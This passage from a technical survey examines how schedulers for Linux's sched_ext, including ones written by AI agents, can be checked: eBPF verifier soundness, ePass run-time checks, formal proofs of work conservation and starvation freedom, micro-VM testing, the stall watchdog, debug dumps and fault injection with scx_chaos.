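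Other researchers have proved individual operations correct. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) presents a new way to multiply tristate numbers and machine-checked proofs of tristate arithmetic. Linux adopted the new method in version 6.18.

All these proofs concern numeric calculations. The verifier also has to track pointers, locks and references, and to decide correctly when it can skip a path. Gbadamosi and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether the verifier as a whole is sound. They said this is hard because the verifier has a great many features and its code changes considerably with every kernel release.

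### Contradictory records on impossible paths

Even with Agni's proofs, the verifier spent more than three years producing impossible records, in which the interval and the tristate number contradict each other as described earlier. If a branch narrows the interval to 0–10 but the tristate number allows only 15, the verifier may raise the lower limit to 15, leaving an interval from 15 to 10. It then reports an internal error, resets the record to "any value" and continues.

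Agni did not detect this because its rule covers only values that can occur. If a real value satisfies a branch condition, the new record must still include it. When no value satisfies the condition, any record meets the rule, including a contradictory one.

Vishwanathan and colleagues proved that no real run can take a branch that produces a contradiction, provided the verifier starts with a record that allows at least one value. These contradictions therefore don't let unsafe code run, but they cause the verifier to reject some safe programs, because it may find an error in code that the program can never reach.

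The researchers built five safe programs in which an impossible branch contained a forbidden operation, such as a write outside the stack. The standard verifier rejected all five, and their modified version accepted them. They also put a loop on an impossible branch. With 350,000 iterations, the standard verifier exceeded its limit of one million instructions and rejected the program, while the modified version accepted it after analysing 10 instructions. But the two versions gave the same verdict on all 5,563 configurations of existing test programs and of Cilium. So contradictions of this kind are probably rare in established programs, although one caused the Cilium outage mentioned earlier.

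### Adding run-time checks and analysing the program again

ePass addresses both false rejections and unsound acceptances by adding run-time checks to eBPF programs. Unlike Rex, it keeps the verifier, which analyses the changed program before the kernel runs it. Huang (2026), in *Research Update*, describes how a program passes through the system:

1. The loader submits the program to the verifier. A small addition to the kernel, 112 lines long, records the types and ranges that the verifier worked out for each register.
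2. If the verifier rejects the program, ePass looks for a repair that fits the error. It changes the program in user space and submits it again. This can continue until the verifier accepts the program or ePass reaches a limit on attempts.
3. Once the verifier has accepted the program, ePass can insert further run-time checks. One of them tests the divisor before a division and ends the program if it is zero.
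4. The verifier analyses the final version, and the kernel loads it only if it passes.

Administrators decide which changes ePass may make. If a change is faulty, the verifier should reject the program, because it still makes the final check. The added checks can stop a program early but can't give it access to anything the verifier hasn't approved.

Huang's team compared ePass with two other systems on 23 real programs that the verifier had wrongly rejected. The verifier accepted 21 of them with ePass, 19 with BCF, and 2 with KFlex, which also adds run-time checks to eBPF programs. BCF is better at proving difficult facts about numbers, but it can't change a program, so it can't repair bad instructions generated by the compiler. The test is small, and the programs come from the ePass team's own collection, so a difference of two programs doesn't show that ePass is generally better than BCF.

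For unsound acceptances, the team went through eBPF vulnerabilities published between 2020 and 2024 and identified 19 that ePass's checks can stop:

| Class of vulnerability | Number |
|---|---|
| Reading uninitialised memory, or reading or writing out of bounds | 10 |
| A value at run time differs from what the verifier inferred | 7 |
| A program runs endlessly or far too long | 2 |

Only five of the 19 vulnerabilities had public attack code. The team ran all five attacks on vulnerable kernels, and ePass stopped each one. For the other 14, the team inferred from each bug's cause that ePass would work. Huang doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the team examined in total, so readers can't calculate what share ePass would stop.

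ePass partly depends on the analysis it is meant to back up. If the verifier infers a wrong range and ePass uses that range to build its check, the check can miss the error. ePass also can't stop faults in parts of the kernel that an eBPF program's own instructions and data don't reveal. This is a significant gap, given how many of the vulnerabilities that Chen and colleagues counted were in the runtime. As of June 2026, ePass did not yet support programs in which one eBPF function calls another, and some programs that jump to other eBPF programs still caused problems.

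Some of ePass's features would be useful for schedulers. Red-black trees, which keep tasks sorted by priority, are infeasible in ordinary eBPF because the verifier can't follow their pointers. ePass can translate pointer-based structures into operations on maps, with a range check on each access. The team has built linked lists and search trees this way. In single-threaded tests, they were often faster than the same structures in a kernel module, but a scheduler's callbacks run on many CPUs at once.

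ePass can also add counters to loops. It first gives every loop a temporary limit and lets the verifier analyse the program. It then removes the counters from loops that never reached the limit and divides the remaining instruction budget among the others. In one test, ePass ended a loop that had exceeded its budget after about 20 milliseconds, while a system with a separate watchdog had not stopped it after 50. That is much sooner than the 250 milliseconds that `may_goto` allows, but still a long time for a scheduler callback.

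## Static analysis for starvation and unfairness

After the verifier accepts a scheduler, SchedCP's second stage checks for starvation and unfairness without running the code. Zheng and colleagues do not publish the rules for this stage, and no other published tool appears to analyse sched_ext code for these faults. The closest published work proves properties of schedulers written in special languages, or of mathematical models of schedulers.

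### A lost task that breaks no memory rule

The verifier analyses one run of one callback, but starvation develops over many calls. A scheduler can also keep its list of waiting tasks in its own memory, such as a map, instead of a dispatch queue. The list stores each task as an identification number, which the verifier treats like any other number. It does not track that a task depends on that number.

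Suppose `enqueue` stores the numbers of waiting tasks in an array with four slots, and starts again at the first slot after the last:

```c
slot = tail % 4;
waiting[slot] = task_id;
tail = tail + 1;
```

The remainder after dividing by 4 is always between 0 and 3, so every write stays inside the array and the verifier accepts the code. But if five tasks wake up before `dispatch` has removed any, the fifth number overwrites the first. The first task is still ready to run, but no callback can find it.

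To catch this mistake, an analysis needs a rule that covers both callbacks, for example that every number `enqueue` stores must later reach `dispatch`. It also has to consider how many tasks could wake up between two calls, which depends on the workload, not the code.

What the analysis must prove depends on how starvation is defined. If starvation means that a task never runs, the proof must show that the task eventually gets a CPU, whatever sequence of calls follows. If it means that a task waits longer than a stated limit, the proof must also bound the time between calls.

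### Why there can be no first bad state

A common way to prove that a property holds over an endless series of calls is to show that no single call can be the first to violate it. Dwivedi's May 2026 slides use this approach for schedulers, with preconditions (what must be true before an operation) and postconditions (what must be true after it) for two operations, push and pop.

A scheduler with one queue for all CPUs illustrates the argument. Push handles a task that has become ready, and pop finds work for a CPU whose task has just stopped. A state is bad if a CPU is idle while a task is waiting in the queue. Both operations have the same precondition and postcondition, which is that the state is not bad.

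| Operation | Situation | Action | Why the new state is not bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A CPU is idle, so the queue must be empty | Give the task to the idle CPU | The queue is still empty |
| Push | No CPU is idle | Add the task to the queue | There is still no idle CPU |
| Pop | The queue has a task, so all other CPUs must be busy | Run the first task in the queue | Every CPU is busy |
| Pop | The queue is empty | Leave the CPU idle | No task is waiting |

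The scheduler starts with an empty queue, which is a good state. The table shows that neither push nor pop can turn a good state into a bad one, so no bad state ever occurs.

This proves work conservation, but ruling out starvation needs a further argument. If push always adds tasks to the end of the queue, new arrivals can't get ahead of a waiting task, and every pop moves it one place forward. Suppose a task is ninth in the queue, there are four CPUs, and no task runs for more than 5 milliseconds at a time. The CPUs together then pop at least four tasks every 5 milliseconds, so the ninth task gets a CPU within 15 milliseconds.

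The starvation argument would fail if pop chose the most urgent task instead of the first, because urgent tasks could keep arriving and overtaking the others. The work conservation proof would still hold, since pop would never leave a CPU idle while a task was waiting.

Both arguments assume that every task may run on every CPU and each operation finishes before the next one starts. A scheduler can enforce this order with a lock around the queue, but the CPUs would then have to wait for one another.

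### Ipanema and CPUs that act at the same time

Schedulers often give each CPU its own queue to avoid this waiting, and move tasks between queues when the load becomes uneven. Lozi and colleagues found their four work conservation bugs in this kind of code. Several of them then developed Ipanema, a restricted language for writing schedulers that lets a computer prove they are work-conserving.

Lepers, Gouicem and colleagues, in *Provable Multicore Schedulers with Ipanema*, begin with the simplest definition of the property:

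(∃c . O(c)) ⇒ (∀c′ . ¬I(c′))

This means that if some CPU c is overloaded, no CPU c′ is idle. A real scheduler can't always satisfy this condition. An idle CPU reads the load of all the others without locking them, picks the busiest, locks it and tries to take a task. By then, the busiest CPU's tasks may have finished or gone to sleep. If so, the attempt fails, and the first CPU stays idle even if another CPU has meanwhile become overloaded.

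Lepers and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property, concurrent work conservation:

∃c . (O(c) ∧ ¬fork(c) ∧ ¬unblock(c) …) ⇒ ∀c′ . ¬(I(c′) ∧ …)

Here, an overloaded CPU doesn't count if it became overloaded because a task was created (fork) or woke up (unblock) while the scheduler was balancing the load. The dots stand for similar exceptions. The scheduler is therefore only required to find work that was there throughout the balancing.

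Lawall, Muller and Aponte (2019), in *Julia’s adventures with Why3*, show how an Ipanema policy takes tasks from another CPU:

1. It considers only CPUs that have more than one task, counting the one that is running.
2. It picks the one with the highest load.
3. It moves a waiting task if the difference in load between the two CPUs is greater than the load of the task.
4. It stops taking tasks from that CPU when the two loads are equal.

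Suppose CPU 0 is idle and CPU 1 has four tasks, each with a load of 1. The difference in load is 4, so CPU 0 takes a task and the loads become 1 and 3. The difference is now 2, which is still more than 1, so CPU 0 takes another and the loads become equal.

If nothing else changes during the steps, an idle CPU can always take at least one task from an overloaded one. The overloaded CPU has at least two tasks, so if every task has some load, its total load is greater than that of any one waiting task. The idle CPU's load is zero, so the difference is large enough to allow a move.

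To cover cases in which something does change, the proof divides the code into blocks, each with a single read or write of a shared variable. Other CPUs may create, wake or end tasks between any two blocks, and the proof must show that concurrent work conservation holds at the end of load balancing for every possible order of these events. Ipanema requires policies to declare their shared variables, which keeps the number of blocks small enough to make the proof practical.

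The Ipanema compiler translates each policy into C, which becomes a kernel module, and into WhyML, the language of the proof tool Why3. Why3 generates the statements to be proved and passes them to logic solvers. The proof and the running code therefore come from the same source file, but the guarantee depends on both translations and the C library that the policy uses being correct.

Lawall and colleagues report that proving took 6.5 minutes on two CPU cores. Solvers proved the policy-specific code without human help, but the researchers had to guide the proofs of the general library (about 2,150 lines) and of a 263-line proof skeleton.

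They also warn that if the assumptions contradict each other, a solver can "prove" any property, because a false statement implies anything. The solver doesn't report that the proof relies on a contradiction. Small changes can introduce such contradictions, and Why3 has a feature that helps detect them.

Lepers and colleagues wrote three policies in Ipanema, two modelled on Linux's former default scheduler and one on FreeBSD's. The policies performed about as well as the former Linux default or better, so the restrictions did not make them slow. But each policy has only 222 to 365 lines, while mature sched_ext schedulers have up to 4,000 lines of eBPF code, according to a Linux Plumbers Conference presentation.

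Ipanema's proofs cover work conservation but not starvation, and its compiler produces kernel modules, not eBPF programs. *BeePL* (2025) describes a restricted language that compiles to eBPF. Its compiler extends CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. But BeePL's proofs concern memory safety, termination and control flow, which the verifier already checks. An agent would need a language that combines Ipanema's scheduling proofs with BeePL's eBPF output.

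### When a write arrives late

A proof that covers every order of reads and writes can still miss faults if it assumes that all CPUs see each write immediately. In practice, a CPU may hold a write in a buffer and carry out a later read before other CPUs see the write.

Suppose one CPU adds a task to a queue and then checks whether any CPU is idle. At the same moment, another CPU marks itself as idle and then checks the queue. If writes were visible immediately, at least one CPU would read the other's write. With buffered writes, the first CPU may find no idle CPU and the second may find an empty queue. The task then waits while the second CPU sleeps, which is the bad state that the push and pop argument rules out.

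In *blitmus*, Mohan (2026) measured this pattern with small eBPF programs. Each of two CPUs set its own flag and then read the other's. In 41 million runs on each machine, both CPUs missed the other's flag in 46.3% of runs on an arm64 processor and 4.1% on an x86 processor. A memory barrier, which makes a CPU complete its earlier writes before it reads, reduced both figures to zero.

However, the barrier has to survive translation into machine code. eBPF has no dedicated barrier instruction, so programmers use an addition that returns a value, which they ignore. The Clang 19 compiler replaced this with an ordinary addition because nothing used the result, so the barrier did nothing on arm64, RISC-V and PowerPC processors. Mohan found two other faults that broke eBPF programs' assumptions about shared memory, one in the just-in-time compilers for two types of processor and one in kernel functions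 that manage memory. All functional tests had passed despite the three faults. None of the faults was in an eBPF program, so a proof about a scheduler's source code would not have found them.

### Six policies in a proof assistant

Fatima, Minhas and Rashid (2026), in *A Comparative Formal Verification Framework for General-Purpose CPU Scheduling in Rocq*, leave out these complications and study the scheduling rules themselves. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is a program in which people write mathematical proofs and the computer checks every step. They modelled six policies:

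- First-in, first-out (FIFO) runs the job that arrived first.
- Shortest job first (SJF) runs the job with the shortest expected running time.
- Lottery scheduling draws a ticket at random and runs the task that owns it. Tasks with more tickets run more often.
- The multi-level feedback queue (MLFQ) runs tasks from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. A task that uses up its time moves down a queue, and a regular boost moves all tasks back to the top.
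- Stride scheduling gives each task a "pass" value that grows as the task runs, and picks the task with the lowest value.
- The Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS) picks the task with the lowest virtual runtime, which is roughly the CPU time it has had, adjusted for priority.

Fatima and colleagues modelled CFS twice, once with a simple list of tasks and once with a red-black tree, which keeps the tasks sorted. "Open" in the table means that they have not proved the property, though the policy may still have it.

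| Policy | Starvation freedom | Determinism | Fairness | Work conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | proved for a fixed batch | proved | not applicable | proved |
| SJF | proved for a fixed batch | proved | open | proved |
| Lottery | open | does not hold | partial (tickets) | proved if every task has a ticket |
| MLFQ | partial (boost) | proved | open | partial (outside boosts) |
| Stride | open | proved | open | proved |
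| CFS, list | open | proved | open | proved |
| CFS, red-black tree | open | proved | open | proved |

The starvation results for FIFO and SJF assume that all jobs are waiting at the start. By the FIFO theorem, the waiting list is empty after the scheduler takes as many steps as there are waiting jobs. The same is true of SJF with a fixed batch. For example, SJF finishes three jobs that need 1, 1 and 10 milliseconds in three steps. But if a new 1-millisecond job arrives at every step, SJF never reaches the 10-millisecond job. SJF can therefore starve a task on a live system, even though the table lists its starvation freedom as proved.

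For CFS, Fatima and colleagues proved that each step picks the task with the lowest virtual runtime. They have not proved that every waiting task eventually has the lowest value, although this is easy to see in small cases. Suppose one task is waiting with a virtual runtime of 100 milliseconds, two others are at 90, and each run adds 4 to the running task's total. Each of the others passes 100 after three runs, so the waiting task waits for at most six runs. A general proof also has to account for new tasks, which could keep the waiting task from ever running if they kept arriving with lower values.

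The MLFQ result is partial for a similar reason. The proof shows that a boost moves every runnable task to the top queue, but a task there still has to reach the front. For lottery scheduling, the proof shows that each task owns the right number of winning draws, but does not establish its share of CPU time over many draws.

The models leave out preemption, locks and multiple CPUs. "Work conservation" in the table therefore means only that the scheduler can continue whenever a task is runnable. The bugs that Lozi and colleagues found need more than one CPU, so they can't occur in these models. EEVDF, the current default, is not among the six policies.

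### Searching for a workload that breaks the rule

A solver can also look for a counterexample. *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (Goel, Mikek and colleagues, 2023) describes Virelay, a framework for doing this, and applies it to the part of Linux's default scheduler that balances load between CPUs.

Someone first writes a model with two functions. Algorithm makes the scheduling decision, and System calculates what happens until the next decision. A step from state S to state S′ is:

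S′ = System(Algorithm(S))

The user then asks whether a fault can happen, for example whether one task can get less than 40% of the CPU time that another gets. The solver may choose any starting state and any task behaviour the model allows. If it finds a series of steps that produces the fault, it returns it as an example. If it proves that no such series exists, the fault cannot happen with the number of tasks and steps in the model. A short handwritten proof can sometimes extend the result to any number of steps, as in the push and pop argument.

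The solver's first examples are often unrealistic. For example, if the model allows a CPU to divide its time unfairly among its own tasks, the solver returns a case of unfairness that no load balancer could correct. The user adds an assumption that rules out this case and runs the solver again. By the end, the user has a list of the conditions under which the property holds.

Goel and colleagues modelled four CPUs in two groups and examined three versions of Linux:

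| Version | CPU idle while tasks wait | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | An idle CPU tries to take work from a CPU that has only one task | A task gets less than 40% of another's time |
| 5.7 | A group's only idle CPU may stay idle when no group is overloaded | A group with three tasks gives none to a group with two |
| 6.8 (pre-release) | The 5.7 bug persists | A task gets less than 60% of another's time |

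The bug in version 5.5 came from how the scheduler chose the busiest CPU. Suppose CPU 1 has three tasks that have each been running 20% of the time recently, and CPU 2 has one task that has been running 90% of the time. The scheduler adds up the percentages and ranks CPU 2 as busier, at 90 compared with 60. An idle CPU in the other group therefore tries to take work from CPU 2, but the scheduler doesn't let it take a CPU's only task, so the three tasks keep sharing CPU 1 while the other CPU stays idle.

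In the model, this lasts for about 160 milliseconds, until the percentages have adjusted. If the three tasks then sleep for a while, their percentages fall and the sequence can start again. Linux developers had found the same bug independently and fixed it in version 5.7.

In version 6.8, the unfairness comes from several CPUs balancing at the same time without coordination. One CPU takes a task from an overloaded CPU, which soon takes it back. The task keeps moving between the two, and the overloaded CPU stays overloaded. The scheduler keeps no record of where a task has been, so it can't detect the pattern.

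Goel and colleagues point out that these faults depend on precise details of the workload, so a small deviation can change the outcome completely. Ordinary tests are therefore likely to miss them. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied Linux scheduler bugs in *kSTEP* and similarly found them hard to observe and even harder to trigger.

The results depend on several simplifications. The model has a fixed number of CPU-intensive tasks, all with the same priority and free to run on any CPU. It assumes each CPU divides its time fairly among its own tasks, and it leaves out some of the load balancer's steps. Virelay also can't handle policies that make random choices, such as lottery scheduling.

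Virelay checks a model rather than the kernel's code. An undergraduate who already knew the load balancer found bugs within three weeks, and adapting the model to another Linux version took less than a day. But a scheduler that an agent has just written would need a new model. If that model describes what the agent intended and the code does something else, the solver will not find the mistake.

### The distance to a sched_ext scheduler

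The table compares these methods by what they analyse and what they assume.

| Method | Object of the proof or search | CPUs | Simultaneous changes | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and pop with one queue | Two abstract operations | any number | no | work conservation |
| Ipanema | Policy in a special language | several | yes | work conservation, with exceptions |
| Rocq models | Mathematical model | one | no | several, each for a simplified policy |
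| Virelay | Handwritten model | four, for Linux | partly | work conservation and fairness |

None of these methods takes a sched_ext scheduler's source code or compiled instructions as input. Research on eBPF has concentrated on other problems. *eBPF Research* (Chaignon, 2026) surveys papers from leading conferences, and the work it lists on improving eBPF includes replacing the verifier, adding run-time checks, and finding bugs in the verifier and compilers.

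The methods also don't cover the user-space program that many sched_ext schedulers include. This program can, for example, calculate priorities and store them in a map for the callbacks to read. If it stores a wrong priority or stops updating the map, a task can starve even though every callback follows its rule. An analysis of the eBPF code alone would have to make assumptions about these values that could be wrong.

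A task can also starve for reasons outside the scheduler. Linux runs some classes of task, such as real-time tasks, before the tasks that sched_ext handles. If higher-class tasks occupy a CPU continuously, the sched_ext tasks on that CPU have to wait, whatever the policy. Righi (2025), in *sched_ext*, listed this as an open issue, with a mechanism called a deadline server as the proposed remedy. A proof that a policy never starves a task must therefore also assume that the policy's CPUs are available to it.

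### Adding Rust and Verus to the verifier

One proposal would keep the verifier and add two further checks, the Rust compiler and Verus. Verus is a tool for proving that Rust code does what its author specified. Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026) explain in *VerusBelt* that Verus uses logic solvers to automate much of the work and can handle both ordinary and unsafe Rust.

For a scheduler, the author would write the preconditions and postconditions of operations such as push and pop next to the code, and Verus would try to prove them. The Rust compiler would catch many memory errors earlier, and the verifier would still analyse the compiled program when it loads. Verus would work directly on the scheduler's source code, whereas Virelay requires someone to keep a separate model up to date.

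The author still has to state the right conditions. In the array example at the start of this section, a postcondition that the new number is in the array would be true even if the new number had overwritten another one. The author also has to specify that all the earlier numbers are still there. Proofs about a task's waiting time would need assumptions about how often the kernel calls `dispatch`, because Verus doesn't analyse the kernel's C code.

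Such proofs have historically taken years of expert work, but *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Someone still has to decide which properties a scheduler should have.

### Schedulers that leave CPUs idle on purpose

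An objection to strict rules is that they would block useful policies. A checker that enforced work conservation would reject schedulers that deliberately leave CPUs idle while tasks wait, as some do. A scheduler might keep one CPU free so that an urgent request can start at once, or let a task wait briefly for the CPU that still has its data in cache.

A rule requiring equal shares of CPU time would be even less suitable, because schedulers for particular workloads often favour some tasks. For example, SchedCP's agent wrote a scheduler that runs the longest task first.

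A checker could allow exceptions, as Ipanema does for tasks that appear during load balancing, but each exception weakens the guarantee. If a rule lets a CPU stay idle whenever the scheduler has reserved it, a faulty scheduler could reserve every CPU, run nothing, and still satisfy the rule. The exception needs a limit, such as a maximum number of reserved CPUs or a maximum time a task may wait.

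Fewer scheduling policies conflict with a limit on waiting time than with work conservation, because even a scheduler that reserves CPUs or favours long tasks is normally meant to run every task eventually. The right limit depends on the workload. An overnight video conversion can wait several seconds without harm, but a task that answers web requests can't.

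## Testing the code in a micro-VM

In its third stage, SchedCP runs the scheduler for the first time, inside a micro-VM. Testing it there can find faults that depend on the order of events, on the kernel's functions or on the scheduler's user-space program, which the verifier never analyses. Zheng and colleagues don't describe their tests, but the sched_ext developers have published their own, and the kernel source shows how sched_ext detects and reports a failing scheduler.

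### How a virtual machine contains a failure

The system inside a virtual machine is called the guest, and the real machine is the host. They share a processor, which translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that only the host can change. As a result, even the guest's kernel can't reach the host's memory.

On Linux, a part of the kernel called KVM controls these processor features. ktstr, an early-stage test harness for Linux schedulers, uses KVM to start a new guest for each test. Some rented machines don't offer hardware virtualization. ktstr's *CI* warns that GitHub's standard Linux test machines lack it, so developers who use them have to run these tests elsewhere.

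The host runs the software that emulates the guest's virtual devices, so a bug in that software could still let the guest's code reach the host. Micro-VMs such as Firecracker reduce this risk by having very few devices.

The micro-VM also isolates the scheduler's user-space program, which normally needs administrator rights to load the callbacks. Those rights apply only inside the guest. The host deletes the guest after the test, so a damaged file or changed setting can't affect the next test.

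The tools differ in what they put inside the guest. The sched_ext project uses virtme-ng, which runs a chosen kernel on a virtualized version of the host machine's file system. Righi explains in *Commit Graph* (2024) that this makes newly compiled schedulers available in the guest immediately. ktstr packs the scheduler into a small file system that the guest loads into memory at startup.

### A test run from start to finish

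A test of a new scheduler goes through these steps:

1. Build. The test service compiles the scheduler and chooses a kernel with sched_ext enabled, ideally the version that the live machine runs.
2. Load. The guest starts, and its verifier analyses the callbacks. ktstr's *BPF Verifier* describes a mode that repeats this step for different kernel versions and CPU layouts, and reports how many instructions each analysis took. Kernel developers added a similar loading test for sched_ext programs to their own automated tests in June 2025, as Solodrai announced in *BPF CI update* (2025).
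3. Attach. The new scheduler takes over from EEVDF. The file `/sys/kernel/sched_ext/state` now contains `enabled`, and `/sys/kernel/sched_ext/root/ops` contains the scheduler's name.
4. Run a workload, such as a benchmark or a set of CPU-intensive processes.
5. Read the results, including any error report from the kernel, and discard the guest.

The service should check the state file again after the workload. If the kernel removes a faulty scheduler partway through the workload, the tasks continue under EEVDF, and the benchmark may finish normally. Its score would then partly reflect EEVDF's performance.

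A scheduler can also be active without handling the workload. If it handles only tasks that opt in, a benchmark that doesn't opt in runs under the default scheduler. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the `ext.enabled` line in each task's `sched` file shows whether sched_ext handles that task.

sched-ext's *ci*, a change to the project's automated tests from December 2023, describes a basic version of such a run. Each scheduler has 30 seconds after the guest has started. The host kills the guest after 60 seconds, which catches kernels that have crashed or hung. If one scheduler fails, the whole run fails, according to sched-ext's *Commit Graph*. Two schedulers were initially exempt, one because it needed a special configuration and the other because of known problems. A later version of sched-ext's workflow downloads and builds the newest development kernel, so the tests can reveal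 an incompatible kernel change before its release. These short runs test whether a scheduler starts and keeps running, but tell developers little about how well it schedules.

### How the stall watchdog finds a waiting task

The watchdog's code is in the main source file of sched_ext, Heo and Vernet's *BPF extensible scheduler class* (2022), which kernel developers have continued to update. For each CPU, the kernel keeps a list of runnable tasks and records when each one began waiting. The watchdog checks these lists at regular intervals. If a task has waited longer than the timeout, the watchdog stops the scheduler and gives a message naming the task, such as "worker[812] failed to run for 31.204s".

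The kernel keeps these lists, so the watchdog can find a task that the scheduler has lost track of. It would catch both the scheduler with the empty `dispatch` callback and the one that overwrites a task's number in its four-slot array.

A file of definitions, Heo's *BPF extensible scheduler class* (2025), sets the default timeout at 30 seconds. This is also the maximum, but a scheduler's author can choose a shorter one. The watchdog scans the lists at intervals of half the timeout. If several schedulers are loaded, which newer kernels are beginning to support, it uses the shortest timeout among them. A task can pass the limit just after one scan and stay unnoticed until the next:

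| Timeout | Time between scans | Wait before the watchdog reports the task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s (default and maximum) | 15 s | 30 to 45 s |
| 10 s | 5 s | 10 to 15 s |
| 2 s | 1 s | 2 to 3 s |

With the default timeout, the watchdog can't report a stall during a 30-second test, even if a task gets stuck in the first second. The sched_ext project's tests of December 2023 therefore couldn't detect a stall through the watchdog in any scheduler that kept the default. If a task gets stuck 20 seconds into a test, the test may have to run for 65 seconds before the watchdog reports the stall.

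A test can use a shorter timeout or measure waiting times itself. ktstr lets each test set its own duration and watchdog timeout, and its harness separately checks for long gaps in which a task did not run. The project's sample output includes a failed test with two groups of two workers on two CPUs. One worker was stuck for 3.5 seconds in a test that took about 12 seconds, and the stall was far too short for the watchdog's default timeout to catch. A check that compared only the work done would also have missed it, because the two groups completed 15,230 and 14,870 iterations, a difference of about 2%.

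The watchdog doesn't detect unfairness. A task that runs for 1 millisecond every 29 seconds never reaches the 30-second limit, although it gets only about 0.003% of one CPU.

A faulty scheduler could also keep the watchdog itself from running. To catch this, the kernel checks the watchdog in the handler for the timer interrupt, which each CPU receives at regular intervals. If the watchdog hasn't run within the timeout, the handler stops the scheduler.

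Real-time tasks can also cause a stall that isn't due to a fault in the scheduler. Righi mentioned the remedy, the deadline server, in 2025, and it is now in the source code. It can give a sched_ext task CPU time even when tasks of a higher class are ready to run.

### The debug dump

When a scheduler triggers an error, the kernel produces a debug dump, and the scheduler's user-space program prints it. The dump starts with the reason for the error and the functions that were running. It then lists the CPUs that have work to do, with the task each one is running and all the tasks waiting there. For each task, it gives the waiting time, the dispatch queue, the remaining time slice and the CPUs the task may run on.

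For the scheduler with the four-slot array, a simplified part of the dump might look like this:

```
worker[812]   -31204ms   dsq_id=(n/a)
worker[815]       -6ms   dsq_id=(n/a)
```

Neither task is in a dispatch queue, because this scheduler keeps its waiting tasks in a map. Task 815 became ready 6 milliseconds ago, which is normal. Task 812 has waited for 31 seconds while the scheduler ran others, so the scheduler has probably lost it. With the empty `dispatch` callback, the dump would instead show the waiting tasks with the number of the scheduler's own queue, which would suggest that nothing is moving tasks out of that queue.

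The kernel can't interpret a scheduler's private data, such as the contents of the array. The scheduler's author can add this data to the dump by writing three optional callbacks, which the kernel runs while it prepares the dump. The dump is limited to 32,768 bytes by default, which may be too small on a busy machine. The kernel first prints the information for the CPU where the error occurred, so that it keeps this part if it has to cut the rest.

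An operator can also request a dump with a special key combination, without stopping the scheduler. This helps when performance is poor but the kernel has detected no error.

The dump records the state of the machine when the kernel detected the error. In a stall, the wrong decision happened at least one full timeout earlier, so an agent has to work backwards from the dump, much as it does from the verifier's log. ktstr can help by rerunning a failed test with probes on the functions that led to a crash and recording the arguments each function received. This may not work for faults that depend on timing, because they may not happen again.

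### The event counters

The kernel also counts 13 kinds of event for each running scheduler. These are the most useful ones for testing, without the prefix `SCX_EV_` that all the names share:

| Counter | What it counts | What a rising count can mean |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT_CPU_FALLBACK` | `select_cpu` chose a CPU that the task can't use, so the kernel picked another | The callback ignores limits on where tasks may run |
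| `INSERT_NOT_OWNED` | The scheduler tried to queue a task that it doesn't hold | Probably a bug, if the count keeps rising |
| `REENQ_LOCAL_REPEAT` | Taking tasks back out of a local queue led to doing so again | The scheduler handles returned tasks wrongly |
| `DISPATCH_KEEP_LAST` | A task kept running because the CPU had no other | Normal under light load, but suspicious if tasks are waiting |
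| `BYPASS_DURATION` | Nanoseconds during which the kernel bypassed the scheduler | The kernel made the scheduling decisions during that time |

The first two counters are valuable because the kernel handles these mistakes silently. It picks another CPU when the scheduler chooses an unusable one and ignores attempts to queue the wrong task, so a scheduler could finish every benchmark while the kernel overrode thousands of its decisions.

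Some counters also rise in a working scheduler. In the kernel documentation's sample output for its minimal scheduler, tasks kept running 123 times because no other task was available, and the kernel refilled time slices 456,789 times with the default value. All the other counters were zero. None of the 13 counters measures how long tasks wait or how evenly they share CPU time, so a scheduler can starve a task while every counter looks normal.

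### Overload and deliberate delays

Ordinary benchmarks seldom produce the unusual conditions in which many faults appear. Overloading the machine is one way to create such conditions. In *Writing production ready schedulers with sched_ext*, Hillion and Hodges run 3,000 CPU-intensive processes for 35 seconds and expect other applications to remain usable.

The watchdog might stop a fair scheduler in a small guest, even though the scheduler would have no trouble under the same load on a large server. Suppose the scheduler runs 3,000 processes in turn, with time slices of 20 milliseconds. On 100 CPUs, each process waits about 0.6 seconds between turns. In a guest with two CPUs, each process waits about 30 seconds, which is the watchdog's limit.

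Another approach is to schedule badly on purpose. Jake Hillion, an engineer at Meta, built the scx_chaos scheduler to do this. Its documentation describes it as designed to amplify race conditions, faults that occur only when events happen in a particular order. In *scx_chaos*, Hillion (2025) lists features that introduce random delays, random reductions in CPU frequency and pauses after chosen kernel functions. A feature that inverts the priorities of tasks waiting for a lock was still in progress.

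scx_chaos is an extension of an ordinary scheduler called p2dq. It delays a task in three steps:

1. When a task selected for a delay becomes ready to run, `enqueue` puts it in a separate queue with a release time.
2. Each time the kernel calls `dispatch`, the callback first looks for tasks in that queue whose release time has passed.
3. It hands those tasks to p2dq, which schedules them as usual.

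Hillion gives an example of kernel code that such delays can affect. The code sends a request to a device and checks for a response in a loop until a time limit. If a check finds no response, the code sleeps for up to 2 milliseconds. If the scheduler doesn't run the task again until after the time limit, the loop ends without another check, and the code can report a timeout even though the response has arrived. The code also holds a lock throughout, so other tasks that need the lock have to wait.

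Hillion also ran the kernel's tests for control groups, which manage the resources of sets of tasks, with scx_chaos set to a delay frequency of 0.2 and delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The number of output lines containing "ok" fell from 559 to 147, so most of the result lines disappeared. The count includes lines that say "not ok", so we can't tell from it how many tests failed.

In this experiment, the scheduler caused the problems and Hillion was testing the other software. The result still matters for AI-written schedulers, because a scheduler that occasionally delayed tasks by 100 milliseconds could disrupt the same programs. The watchdog would not report these delays, which are far below even a 2-second timeout.

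Adding these delays to an agent's own scheduler would take considerable work. Hillion found p2dq hard to extend because its author had not designed it as a library, and calling its functions could have unexpected side effects. Hillion and Bechberger's *Concurrency Testing using Custom Linux Schedulers* (2025) describes how custom schedulers can also be used to search for faults in ordinary applications.

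### The kernel's own sched_ext tests

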